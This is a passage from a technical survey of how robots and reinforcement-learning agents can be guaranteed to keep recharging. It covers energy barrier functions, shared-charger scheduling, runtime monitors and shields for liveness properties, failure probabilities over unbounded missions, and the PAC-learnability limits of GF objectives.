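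The reference point moves faster when the robot uses more power. This corrects for small errors in the power model, since a robot that drains its battery too fast also gets home sooner. But driving faster also takes more power, and above a certain error no speed satisfies both relations. Fouad and colleagues give a formula for this threshold. With the power model from their simulations, including 20 W for the payload, the threshold is about 7 W at a return speed of 0.5 m/s, where the expected draw is about 44 W. In the same model, turning can add as much as 75 W, so they reserve extra energy for the stretch around each bend.

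In simulation, one robot explored three mazes, each scaled to 30 by 30 metres, with an energy budget of 12 kJ and 50 runs per setting. The barrier function was compared with a rule common in commercial robots, which sends the robot home when its remaining energy falls to a fixed percentage. At a return speed of 0.1 m/s, the robot covered a median of 268 m² with a 30% threshold and 204 m² with the barrier function, but with the threshold it exceeded the budget in most runs. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covered 5% more area with the barrier function than with a 50% threshold, and 20% more than with a 60% threshold. It covered 10% less than with a 30% threshold, but that threshold again led to many budget violations.

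This comparison shows that it helps to account for the way home. It is weaker evidence for barrier functions, because a simpler rule could also compare the remaining energy with the energy the path requires and turn back when the two are equal. Fouad and colleagues also assume that obstacles never move, so the guarantee no longer applies if someone shuts a door on the frozen path.

### One charger for several robots

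So far, every robot could charge as soon as it arrived. *meSch* (Naveed, Dang and colleagues, 2024) covers a team of robots that share a single charger, which only one can use at a time. The charger may be moving, for example on a rover that follows its own route and does not need recharging.

Their scheduler does not use a barrier function. It repeats these steps at short intervals, with the times given here taken from their experiments:

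1. It predicts where the charger will be in 18 seconds and places a meeting point above it.
2. It calculates a reserve for landing. The charger's position is uncertain, so the reserve covers the flight from the meeting point to the farthest edge of the region that contains the charger with 95% confidence.
3. For each robot, it plans a candidate trajectory that continues the task for 2 seconds and then flies to the meeting point.
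4. It accepts the candidates if every robot can complete its own with the reserve intact and the robots' returns are far enough apart. Otherwise, the robot with the least flight time left follows its previously accepted trajectory, which already ends at the charger.

The last step makes the schedule fail-safe, because a robot never gives up a return path it has enough energy to complete until it has another. The proof is by induction over the intervals and assumes that the checks succeed at the start and that the planner can always find the trajectories it needs.

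The scheduler sorts the robots by remaining flight time to space out their returns. The robot k places behind the first must have more than T_R + T_E + kT_δ seconds left, where T_R is the time to reach the charger (18 seconds), T_E is the interval between decisions (1.5 seconds in the hardware tests), and T_δ is the time each robot occupies the charger, including a 15-second buffer. With three identical quadrotors, the scheduler must therefore send one home when each has 49.5 seconds left. Each could reach the charger with 19.5, so sharing it shortens the first robot's work by 30 seconds.

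These numbers are low because Naveed and colleagues assume instantaneous recharging. In the Boston University planners' battery model, recharging takes three times as long as the flight. Two quadrotors with that battery would fail the scheduler's first check, because the second could not stay in the air while the first recharged. One charger could serve both only if it swapped batteries or charged much faster.

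In a simulation with four quadrotors, the full scheduler produced eight charging visits without overlap or energy violation. A version that checked only the gaps between visits let the energy fall below the minimum four times. An earlier method designed for single robots kept all four above the minimum but twice sent them to the charger together.

The reserve for a moving charger also leaves more energy unused. In simulations with 40 quadrotors, the robots returned to a fixed charger with about 3% of their charge left, and to a moving one with about 8%. This reserve doesn't cover every case, since the charger has up to a 1 in 20 chance of being outside a 95% region. The schedule also depends on a central computer, whose failure could bring robots to the charger at the same time. The schedule tolerates the loss of a robot, but Naveed and colleagues do not guarantee that it can take in a new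 one.

### More chargers instead of tighter control

A designer can also reduce ρ(p) by placing chargers so that one is always within reach. Naveed and colleagues mention earlier work on choosing where to place shared chargers, and Fouad and colleagues mention a method in which other robots leave full batteries along the route.

Suppose the robot from the earlier example works in a long hallway with a charger every 30 m. It is never more than 15 m from a charger, so it needs at most 600 J to reach one. It can therefore use a fixed threshold and go to the nearest charger when it has 600 J left above its minimum. Fixed thresholds failed in the mazes because the energy needed to return varied too much from place to place. With enough chargers, the threshold can cover the worst place without wasting much energy elsewhere. The robot still has to obey the threshold, because if it stands still between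 two chargers, it will eventually have too little energy to reach either.

### Tests on hardware

Each of the four methods has been through at least one test with physical robots:

| Study | Robots | Energy supply | Length of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notomista and Egerstedt | Seven small wheeled robots | Real batteries and wireless chargers | Not stated in the text | Measured charge stayed within its limits. |
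| Ames and colleagues | Six small wheeled robots with six charging stations | Simulated batteries | Much longer than one charge | The robots recharged and kept monitoring the area. |
| Fouad and colleagues | One rover exploring corridors | Measured power use, 7 kJ allotment, simulated battery swap | One run | The rover used up its allotment just as it got back. |
| Naveed and colleagues | Three quadrotors with a fixed charger; two with a moving rover | Recharging assumed instantaneous | 150 seconds each | One quadrotor went to recharge while the others kept flying. |

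The first two tests took place on the Robotarium, a testbed for small robots that researchers can use remotely. Of the four tests, only the one with seven robots used real chargers to refill real batteries. The arena measures 4.5 by 3.5 metres, so no robot was more than about 6 metres from a charger. The seven-robot test is good evidence that the robots can divide their time between work and charging, but it hardly tests whether they can judge how much energy a long trip back to a charger needs.

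The rover had to make longer trips. Fouad and colleagues argue that simulating the battery swap does not affect the result, because the power needed to drive depends on the robot and the floor. That is reasonable for the energy used in driving, but the run did not test charging, and a single run gives little evidence of how often the method would fail. The quadrotors flew in an arena where 17 cameras tracked them, so their position data was much more precise than it would be outdoors.

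All these tests were indoors. The longest energy record in the four works comes from a 24-hour experiment with a solar-powered robot, which Notomista and Egerstedt used to check their battery model, not their controller. Outdoors, the energy a robot needs to get home can change while it is away. Fouad and colleagues say that in wind or snow a robot would have to keep updating its power model during the mission, and they leave this to future work.

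## Can the requirement be enforced while the agent runs?

A barrier function enforces the energy budget during the run by changing the robot's commands. This works because the budget is a safety property. GF c, by contrast, is a liveness property, so nothing the robot has done so far can show whether it is violating GF c.

### What a monitor can conclude from a finite record

Suppose a monitor records the robot's cell after every step and reports a result as soon as that result is certain. For G ¬(cell = 6), it can report a violation when the robot enters cell 6. For F c, it can report success at the first visit to the charger. For GF c, it can never report a violation or success, because whatever the robot has done so far, it may recharge regularly from then on or never recharge again. Computer scientists call such a property non-monitorable.

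A monitor that also uses the rules of the corridor can report failure once the robot is stranded, but it can still never report success, because a robot on its charger can move out to cell 6.

Bounded recurrence avoids the problem, because the monitor only has to count the steps since the last visit.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

Fred Schneider, who had defined liveness with Alpern, later asked which requirements a mechanism can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping it before it breaks a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. As Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), points out, such a mechanism knows what the program has done, but not what it will do next or what it could have done instead. He derives three conditions that an enforceable requirement must meet:

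- It judges each run separately. AG EF c fails this condition, because it depends on what else the robot could have done.
- If it rejects a finite run, it also rejects every continuation of that run. The program might stop at that point, so the mechanism cannot let it carry on in the hope that things will improve.
- If it rejects an infinite run, it already rejects some finite beginning of it. GF c fails this condition.

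Only safety properties meet all three conditions. The rule that no user is forever denied a resource, one of Schneider's examples, has the same form as the recharging requirement. It is not a safety property, but it becomes one if it sets a maximum waiting time. A designer can likewise enforce bounded recurrence instead of GF c, since any run that meets the deadline also satisfies GF c. The mechanism then also stops some acceptable runs, a drawback Schneider mentions for stricter policies in general.

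Stopping a program that has done no harm yet is reasonable, but stopping does not work well for a robot. Suppose the corridor robot is at (5, 5) and its program's next action is to wait. If the monitor halts the robot there and it keeps drawing power, its charge falls to 4 and it breaks the budget anyway. If the monitor also cuts the power, the robot keeps its 5 units but never gets home. Schneider acknowledges that this kind of mechanism cannot enforce every safety property.

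He also says that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one is "not materially different" from stopping the program. The difference matters for the robot, because a replacement step can take it home. But this requires an acceptable step, and there is none at (6, 4).

### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that monitors can enforce some non-safety properties if they can edit a program's actions. Security researchers had commonly believed that monitors could enforce only safety properties, whatever they did on detecting a violation. The paper's edit automata can suppress an action that the program attempts and insert one that it did not. Under the paper's definition, an enforcer must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through always satisfy the property, and transparent, meaning that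 it does not change runs that already satisfy the property.

Schneider mentions a policy for electronic commerce that forbids runs in which a customer pays and the seller never provides the service. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the seller provides the service, then release it. If the seller never does, nobody outside the program sees a payment.

This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The class includes all safety properties and some liveness properties. It includes GF c if we count a finite run as acceptable when it ends at the charger. In theory, an edit automaton could enforce GF c by storing the robot's moves until they add up to a round trip and then releasing them together. If the program never issued moves that returned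 the robot to the charger, the automaton would release nothing and the robot would stay there.

A real robot cannot work like this, because its program chooses each move based on the result of the last one. If the monitor holds back the step into cell 1, the robot's sensors still show cell 0, and the program gets no data about what is in cell 1. The monitor also cannot stop the battery from draining or someone from shutting the door while it stores moves. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) adapts edit automata to systems in which the monitor cannot suppress some actions. The adapted automata cannot enforce some properties that unrestricted edit automata can.

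Storage also limits enforcement, because the wait for a round trip has no bound and the monitor may have to store any number of moves. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), which applies such monitors to industrial machinery, notes that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some of the properties that finite automata can describe.

Inserting actions suits a robot better, because the monitor can let the robot work and then insert a trip home. However, *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) points out that whoever writes the monitor must specify by hand when it inserts or suppresses an action. For GF c, the monitor will interfere with some acceptable runs whatever moment they choose.

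An enforcer that must immediately pass on or replace each move cannot be both sound and transparent for GF c. Suppose it is sound, so that every run it produces satisfies GF c. Given a program that never recharges, it must replace some move, say the nth. Now take a second program that proposes the same first n moves but later recharges infinitely often. The enforcer receives the same first n moves, so it replaces the nth one again, although this run already satisfied GF c and a transparent enforcer would have left it unchanged.

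### What a shield leaves undone

A shield also acts immediately, checking each action the agent proposes and replacing any that would break a formal requirement. Researchers often combine shields with reinforcement learning because a learning agent tries actions that nobody has approved.

Most shields enforce only safety properties. For example, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields for environments whose probabilities the designer must estimate from samples. Its method accepts only LTL formulas whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. A recharging deadline meets this condition, but GF c does not.

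A shield for GF c can use the winning region without the accompanying strategy. It replaces any action that would take the agent out of the region and allows all others.

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) state that if the environment behaves as assumed, the shielded agent always has a permitted action and, from every state it visits, a strategy that meets all its recurring goals. But the shield does not make the agent follow that strategy. In their words, liveness "remains achievable" but is "strictly not enforced".

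In a corridor where moving and waiting use no energy, the robot could walk back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever. All these states are in the winning region, so the shield would never intervene, and the robot would never recharge.

In the original corridor, the same kind of shield does make the robot keep recharging forever, whatever its program proposes. The shield enforces only a safety property, that the robot never gets stranded, but the robot's battery is limited, so it must recharge at least every ten steps to avoid being stranded there.

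One could instead enforce the strategy itself, which would guarantee GF c even without a battery. But the strategy would then choose every move, so the agent could no longer use what it had learned about doing its task well.

### Repairing a wrong assumption

A shield is only as good as the assumptions behind it. If the environment violates one of them, the agent may end up outside the winning region, where the shield's behaviour is undefined. Georgescu and colleagues' system, RepairRL, looks for such violations and changes the specification during the run:

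1. A checker compares each step with the assumptions about the environment. When a step violates one, the system pauses the agent.
2. A logic-based learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the new specification is realizable. If it is, the tool produces a new shield.
4. If it is not, the tool produces a counter-strategy, which is a way for the environment to defeat the agent. The learning program uses it to weaken the agent's guarantees, and the system repeats the check until some version is realizable.

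Georgescu and colleagues prove that the result is realizable, allows the observed behaviour, and adds no new demand on either side. They also list the changes in a readable form, so an engineer can see which guarantee the system gave up.

The proof does not ensure that any particular guarantee is kept. Suppose the corridor robot is at (5, 5) when each step starts to use 2 units. It can now take only two steps, so it is stranded. The software can still find a realizable specification, but only by dropping the requirement to recharge, and the robot remains stranded.

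### The mine pump

Georgescu and colleagues' first experiment uses Minepump, a standard test problem in which a pump keeps a mine from flooding. The pump must run after the water gets high and stay off after methane appears, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

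After observing this, the system removes the assumption and weakens the pumping rule, so that the pump has to run only if the water is high and there is no methane. It could have weakened the methane rule instead, but Georgescu and colleagues kept that rule because pumping in methane is so dangerous. A designer of a recharging robot would similarly have to say in advance which guarantees the software may give up.

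The agents trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the assumption was true and were tested in one where it could fail. Rewards are negative because they represent electricity, switching and flooding costs. The last column gives the share of test runs that obeyed both repaired rules throughout.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Runs that obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
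| Fixed controller from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent with a repaired shield | −765 | 100% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |

The fixed shield in the table enforced both original rules where it could and left the agent unrestricted where they conflicted. Conflicts were rare, and the agent spent about 99% of its time in the winning region, but a single violation makes a run fail. The learning methods CPO and PPO-Lagrangian limit violations during training but do not replace actions afterwards. Agents trained with them obeyed the rules in the training mine but almost never in the new one.

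Both the fixed controller and the agent with the repaired shield had a 100% success rate. The agent's costs were 25% lower because the shield let it choose when to pump, for instance while electricity was cheap.

Both repaired rules are safety properties, so none of these numbers measures whether a recurring goal is met. A run counts as a success even if the water stays high for as long as the methane lasts. Georgescu and colleagues also tried adding a GF formula, which requires that high water always eventually recede. This made the specification unrealizable, because the methane might never clear. They therefore added the assumption that infinitely often there is no methane for two steps in a row, which is long enough to pump the water out.

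Their checker cannot detect a violation of this new assumption, for the same reason that no monitor can detect a violation of GF c. It can warn an operator that the mine has had no such break for a long time, but the warning does not trigger a repair. A robot that relies on GF open would have the same problem, because the checker would never detect a violation, however long the door stayed shut.

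### The submarine

The second experiment uses Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen. In the specification, a full tank holds 64 units of oxygen, the submarine uses 1 unit per step under water, and the deepest point is 23 steps down. Its rules require that the oxygen never run out and that the submarine rescue divers at each of four depths infinitely often.

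In the test, oxygen started to run out twice as fast once the tank was down to 48 units. The system allowed for the faster rate, found that the specification was no longer realizable, and dropped the recurring goals for the two deepest groups of divers. In the specification, the faster rate never ends once it has begun, so a full tank now lasts 32 steps. The round trips to the four depths take 12, 22, 34 and 46 steps, so both goals had to be dropped.

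Georgescu and colleagues trained each agent for 10 million steps, with five repetitions. All the shielded agents used the learning algorithm PPO.

| Agent | Training score | Test score | Test runs without running out of oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 142 | 0 | 0% |
| Shield that looks only at the oxygen level | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Shield from the original specification | 224 | 0 | 0% |
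| Shield from the repaired specification, used from the start | 262 | 76 | 100% |
| Shield repaired during the run | 225 | 59 | 100% |
| CPO | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 22 | 100% |

During training, the agent without a shield spent about a quarter of its time outside the winning region, where it was still moving but was bound to run out of oxygen. At those times it was in the same situation as the corridor robot at (6, 4).

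The result for oxygen is clear, since a shield built on the wrong rate almost always failed and a repaired one never did. The scores are less certain. The repaired shield's test score of 59 has a standard error of 20, so it does not differ reliably from the 76 of the shield that had the right rate from the start, and its lead over PPO-Lagrangian is only about one and a half standard errors.

The success rate does not include reaching the divers. Georgescu and colleagues explain that reaching them is a liveness-type constraint, which the shield cannot enforce. The submarine does keep renewing its oxygen, but only because every step under water uses some, just as every step in the original corridor uses charge.

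The test conditions also favored the repair method. At the faster rate, 48 units of oxygen last 24 steps, and a submarine at the deepest point needs 23 to reach the surface, so it would arrive with 2 units left. If the change had come at 44 units, a submarine at the bottom would have been stranded before the checker detected anything. A game can also pause while the software repairs the specification, but a real submarine would keep using oxygen, and even one step's delay at the bottom would have left the tank empty when it surfaced. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge that repairs can become slow when the specification is large.

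### Making recharging more likely over time

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), which enforce GF c. The shield changes the probabilities that a finished policy gives to each action. It needs a map of the possible moves, but not the rewards or the likelihood of each outcome.

A strategy template describes infinitely many winning strategies at once by restricting moves in three ways. It forbids unsafe moves and allows co-live moves only finitely often. It also specifies live groups, which are sets of moves. If the agent keeps returning to states where the moves in a group start, it must keep making at least one of them. For GF c on a corridor map without a battery, each cell from 1 to 6 has a live group that contains the step towards the charger. The robot may make other moves from a cell, but if it keeps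 returning there, it must keep taking that step too.

At each step, the shield does the following:

1. It counts how often the robot has been in a live group's starting states since it last made one of the group's moves.
2. It adds γ times this count to the probability of each move in the group. The enforcement parameter γ determines how fast the pressure grows.
3. It sets the probability of every unsafe move to 0 and scales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
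4. It removes every move whose probability is now at most θ, a fixed threshold, and scales the rest again.
5. It picks a move at random with these probabilities. If the move belongs to the live group, the count returns to 0.

For co-live moves, the shield subtracts γ for each earlier use. With γ = 0.05, it rules out such a move after at most 20 uses.

The threshold θ ensures that the robot eventually makes a move whose probability has been growing, because the other moves are removed once their probabilities fall to θ or below. Without the threshold, the robot could keep choosing those other moves, with an ever smaller but positive probability. Anand and colleagues prove that, with the threshold, every possible run from the winning region satisfies the requirement if the template treats chance as an opponent. If the template treats chance as random, a run from the winning region satisfies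 the requirement with probability 1.

No shield that acts immediately can enforce GF c without interfering with some acceptable runs, but Anand and colleagues prove that the designer can make this interference as small as desired. For any fixed length, if γ and θ are small enough, each acceptable beginning of a run of that length stays almost as likely as it was without the shield. For a GF requirement, the long-run average reward can also be kept as close as desired to the original policy's, provided that the agent can win from every state and get from any state to any other.

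In such a place, however, as Anand and colleagues point out, a policy that gives every action some positive probability recharges infinitely often with probability 1 even without a shield. The shield makes the robot recharge more often and, when the template treats chance as an opponent, limits the time between visits to the charger.

### One state and two actions

Suppose a robot has only one state and two actions, recharging and working. Its policy recharges with probability 0.01, and the shield uses γ = 0.05 and θ = 0.1. Recharging is the only move in the live group. After n working steps in a row, the adjusted probabilities are

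- recharge: (0.01 + 0.05n) / (1 + 0.05n)
- work: 0.99 / (1 + 0.05n).

The shield then removes any action with a probability of at most 0.1.

| Working steps since the last charge | Adjusted probability of recharging | Probability after applying θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.057 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| 50 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| 177 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
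| 178 | 0.900 | 1 |

At first, the shield makes recharging less likely than it was under the policy alone. Up to a count of 2, the threshold rules out recharging altogether. From 3 on, recharging becomes steadily more likely, and at 178 the shield removes the option to work, so the robot has to recharge. Anand and colleagues' general formula for the limit on the count, (1/θ − 1)/γ, gives a slightly higher value here, 180.

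The limit is guaranteed, but in practice the robot recharges much sooner. With the shield, it works for an average of six or seven steps between charges, compared with 99 without it. The probability that it reaches a count of 178 is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

A designer can change the limit by adjusting γ or θ. With γ = 1, the shield forces the robot to recharge after nine working steps. Lowering θ to 0.005 while keeping γ at 0.05 avoids the initial suppression but raises the limit to 3,940 steps.

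### Whether the limit protects the battery

Suppose each working step uses 1 unit and the battery holds 10. With γ = 0.05 and θ = 0.1, the robot works ten steps in a row and empties its battery in about 15% of cases. The shield still meets its model's requirement, because the model includes no battery and the 178-step limit has not passed. The robot would probably run out of power after a handful of charges.

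Setting γ to 1 would save this robot, but only because the designer knew how long the battery lasts and chose γ to fit. The problem is harder when the charger is several moves away, because the robot can leave one live group's starting states, wander elsewhere and come back, so the limits on visits multiply. If each of two live groups allows up to 180 visits, the robot may need about 180², or 32,400, visits to get through both. Anand and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to prove that a suitable γ and θ can achieve any chosen frequency of visits up to 1. The theorem cannot be right as printed, because they divide the frequency by the number of states, so it cannot reach 1 if there is more than one state. This error does not affect the way the limits multiply.

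They also suggest raising γ during the run when the battery is low. This is a sensible precaution, and an operator can do it without computing a new shield. But it does not guarantee that the robot gets home, because a higher γ cannot help if the robot is already too far away.

If the model includes the battery's charge, working with 1 unit left is an unsafe move, and the shield sets its probability to 0. The robot then recharges in time for any values of γ and θ, so the live groups are unnecessary for recharging, though they are still useful for other recurring goals, such as returning to cell 5 of the corridor.

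### Tests in a grid world

Anand and colleagues tested STARs on FactoryBot, a set of simulated grids between 5 and 13 cells wide with randomly placed walls. They first trained a robot to collect as much reward as possible and then required it to keep visiting a certain region. This region was far from the rewards in 189 of the 383 grids and close to them in the other 194. The robot took 100,000 steps in each grid.

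For comparison, they made the policy slightly random, so that the robot was certain to wander into the region from time to time. At a similar average reward, the robot with STARs visited the region much more often, because it went there directly. Randomness could not raise the frequency of visits above a very low level, whereas increasing γ raised it steadily but reduced the reward. The reward fell more when the region was far away, because the robot spent more time travelling.

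These results support the claim that γ controls how often the robot visits the region. They show little about how STARs compares with other shields, because Anand and colleagues could not get access to the two most similar tools. The grids also include no battery, so the experiment did not test whether the robot would run out of charge between visits.

They also tried the method on a simulated lunar lander, whose original policy landed safely but not always on the landing pad. With STARs, the lander had to aim for the pad. They provide recordings of this test but no success rate.

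### Retracing the path

STARs can also accept new requirements during a run. The software combines the template for the new requirement with the existing one, and the guarantees still hold if the robot is in the winning region of all the requirements together. If GF c is added halfway through a mission, the robot must still be able to reach a charger from where it is for the guarantees to hold.

Anand and colleagues argue that this is usually no problem for a robot, because most robots can retrace their path to return to any place that matters. A recurring goal that is possible at the start would then stay possible wherever the robot went, as it does in the FactoryBot grids where they added goals.

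The assumption suits a wheeled robot on a level floor with open doors, but not Guo and colleagues' rescue robot on the stairs or Moldovan and Abbeel's rover in its crater.

Even on a level floor, a robot that retraces its path does not regain the charge it used. If it steps from (4, 6) to (5, 5) and back, it ends at (4, 4), in the same cell with 2 fewer units of charge. If someone adds GF c to the mission when the robot is at (6, 4), it can head back along an open corridor, but its battery will run out two cells from the charger.

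## What small failure probabilities do to a promise about for ever

Energy budgets and shields keep a robot from getting stranded as long as their models are right. On a real robot, each trip also carries a small chance of a permanent failure that the model leaves out, such as a seized wheel. If this chance is 0.001, the robot survives n trips with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 trips, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1 in 20,000 for 10,000. The probability that it survives forever is 0, so GF c fails with probability 1.

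A more reliable robot lasts longer, but its probability of surviving forever is still 0. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each trip, it has a 37% chance of surviving a million trips.

The robot can have a positive probability of surviving forever only if its trips keep getting safer fast enough. Let pᵢ be the probability that trip i fails, given that the robot survived all earlier trips, and suppose every pᵢ is below 1. The probability of surviving forever is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is positive exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

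Because 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the probability of surviving n trips is at most e^(−(p₁ + … + pₙ)), which goes to 0 if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the terms after some trip add up to less than ½. The robot survives all of those later trips with probability at least ½, and it survives the finitely many earlier ones with positive probability.

| Probability that trip i fails | Survives 1,000 trips | Survives 1,000,000 trips | Survives forever |
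|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ | 0 |
| 0.001/i | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.001/i² | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The robot in the middle row is certain to fail eventually, but its chance of survival stays above 50% for more than 10³⁰⁰ trips, so the last column can be misleading on its own.

### Wear, ageing batteries and broken chargers

Wear raises the probability of failure on each trip. If that probability starts at 0.001 and doubles over the first 1,000 trips, the robot has a 22% chance of surviving them, compared with 37% if the probability stayed at 0.001. Maintenance that makes the robot as good as new only returns the probability to 0.001, so the sum of the failure probabilities over all trips is still infinite.

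An ageing battery can end a mission even without a random failure. Suppose the corridor robot's battery loses 1 unit of capacity every 500 trips. The robot can make the ten-step trip to cell 5 and back only during the first 500 trips. With 9 or 8 units it can go no further than cell 4 and back, with 7 or 6 no further than cell 3, and so on. After 4,500 trips the battery holds 1 unit, and the robot can no longer leave its charger and return. It can still satisfy GF c and the energy budget by staying on the charger forever, even though it can no longer work in cell 5.

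If one charger breaks, a second helps only if the robot has enough energy left to reach it. Suppose there are chargers in cells 0 and 6, and the robot finds out that a charger is broken only when it arrives. If it leaves cell 0 with 10 units, it must turn back by cell 2 to return with the 6 units it would need to reach cell 6. Keeping this reserve cuts its range from five cells to two. If each charger has the same small chance of breaking every day and nobody repairs them, both will eventually break with probability 1.

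### Weaker promises that can be kept

One reply is to promise survival only for a mission of fixed length. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 trips, the failure probability per trip must be at most about 0.00001. This gives the engineer a definite target, but showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets it would require observing about 300,000 trips without a failure.

Another option is to promise only that each trip succeeds with probability at least 0.999. If maintenance keeps the robot in the same condition, this can stay true however long the mission lasts. The owner then knows what to expect of tomorrow's trip, but someone planning a long mission still has to multiply the probabilities to find the chance that every trip succeeds.

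A third option is to rely on outside repair, so that breakdowns aren't permanent. If the robot breaks down once per 1,000 trips on average and each repair takes as long as 50 trips, it is out of service just under 5% of the time. It also recharges infinitely often with probability 1, as long as repair is always available. If one repair in 1,000 fails for good, the robot eventually stops permanently with probability 1, after a million trips on average.

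A designer can also put a limit on the total risk over an unlimited future, though such a promise needs careful wording. Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, extend safety and liveness to statements about probability. They look at the whole tree of a system's possible runs, with a probability on each branch, instead of at single traces. Three promises that sound alike then fall into different classes:

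- "The robot gets stranded with probability at most 1%" is a safety property. If it is false, the strandings within some finite number of trips already add up to more than 1%.
- "The robot gets stranded with probability less than 1%" is not. If its chances of getting stranded on the first, second and third trips are 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.125%, and so on, the total is exactly 1%, but no finite number of trips reaches it. The promise is not a liveness property either, because a finite part of the tree can already contain more than 1% of strandings.
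- "The robot reaches a charger with probability at least 99.9%" is a liveness property, because any finite part of a tree can continue in a way that makes it true.

Katoen and colleagues also prove that every such property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, as in the theorem for traces. However, an engineer calculates a finite part of the tree from a model. A single robot follows only one branch, so its record cannot refute a promise about small probabilities.

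### Two worlds that a learner cannot tell apart

A robot that has to learn the probabilities from experience faces the same difficulty. Reinforcement learning researchers often ask for a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. After a certain number of samples, the learner must have a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a policy whose chance of meeting the goal is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on δ, ε and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities.

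*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no algorithm can give this guarantee for goals like GF c. The proof uses two worlds that differ only in what follows a rare event.

Suppose a robot is in a hall without a charger. Waiting there uses no energy, and the robot can press a left or a right button. In world 1, each press of the left button has probability p of letting the robot into a charging room, where it stays. Each press of the right button has probability p of dropping it into a pit, where it also stays. Otherwise, nothing happens. In world 2, the buttons have swapped roles.

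In each world, the robot can satisfy GF c with probability 1 by always pressing the correct button. But until something happens, its experience fits both worlds equally well, and when something does happen, the button it just pressed leads to the charging room in one world and to the pit in the other. For any policy, the probabilities of success in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so no policy can be close to optimal in both.

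A learner that has seen nothing happen has at most a 50% chance of producing a good policy in at least one of the two worlds. The probability of seeing nothing in N presses is (1 − p)^N. The learner can therefore meet its guarantee only if ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is at least 16 presses if p is 0.1, 1,609 if p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the learner does not know p, no fixed number of presses is enough. Letting the learner start again after falling into the pit, or even try any action in any state, does not help.

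Yang and colleagues also tested several existing learning algorithms on a two-action example of this kind, with five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They measured how many samples an algorithm needed for a 90% chance of producing a policy within 0.1 of the best. The number rose steeply as p fell, and they report similar results for other algorithms, formulas and environments. They describe the increase as exponential, although their lower bound only requires growth proportional to 1/p.

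Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently reached the same conclusion for two simple kinds of goal, always avoiding something and eventually reaching something. The proof by Yang and colleagues covers every LTL formula for which no fixed number of initial steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it.

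### Which goals can be learned

A formula can be learned with a PAC guarantee exactly when there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the formula holds. Yang and colleagues call such formulas finitary. "The robot reaches the charger within 100 steps" is finitary, while GF c, which requires the robot to return to the charger infinitely often, is not, because no finite part of a run determines whether it holds.

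Bounded recurrence is not finitary either, even though it sets a deadline, because a run that has met every deadline so far may still miss the next one. This affects what the robot can learn. If the hall had a charger that the robot could use between presses, it could meet its deadlines for as long as nothing happened, but no fixed number of successful presses would be enough for it to learn which button leads to the pit.

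The requirement becomes finitary if the designer also fixes the length of the mission, as in "at least once in every k steps, for the first H steps". A rare event with probability p per step then changes the chance of success by at most Hp. For a mission of 10,000 steps and a tolerance ε of 0.01, the learner can ignore any single event with a probability below one in a million, but there is no such threshold over an unlimited future.

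Yang and colleagues mention two other ways to get some guarantee. If the designer knows the smallest probability of any possible transition, the learner can calculate how many samples it needs. Knowing this may be realistic for a door that someone has watched for years, but hardly for wear. The second way is for the algorithm to report the best ε it has achieved so far, although this may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

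The title of *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) appears to contradict the theorem. If the theorem is right, any such algorithm must use information beyond the samples or give a weaker guarantee. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) names a condition that GF c does not meet, because two runs can agree for the first million steps and still differ on GF c. Steps that late hardly affect a discounted sum of rewards.

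### Turning GF c into a reward

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1. To use them for GF c, the designer has to find a reward function that makes the robot prefer the policy most likely to satisfy the formula.

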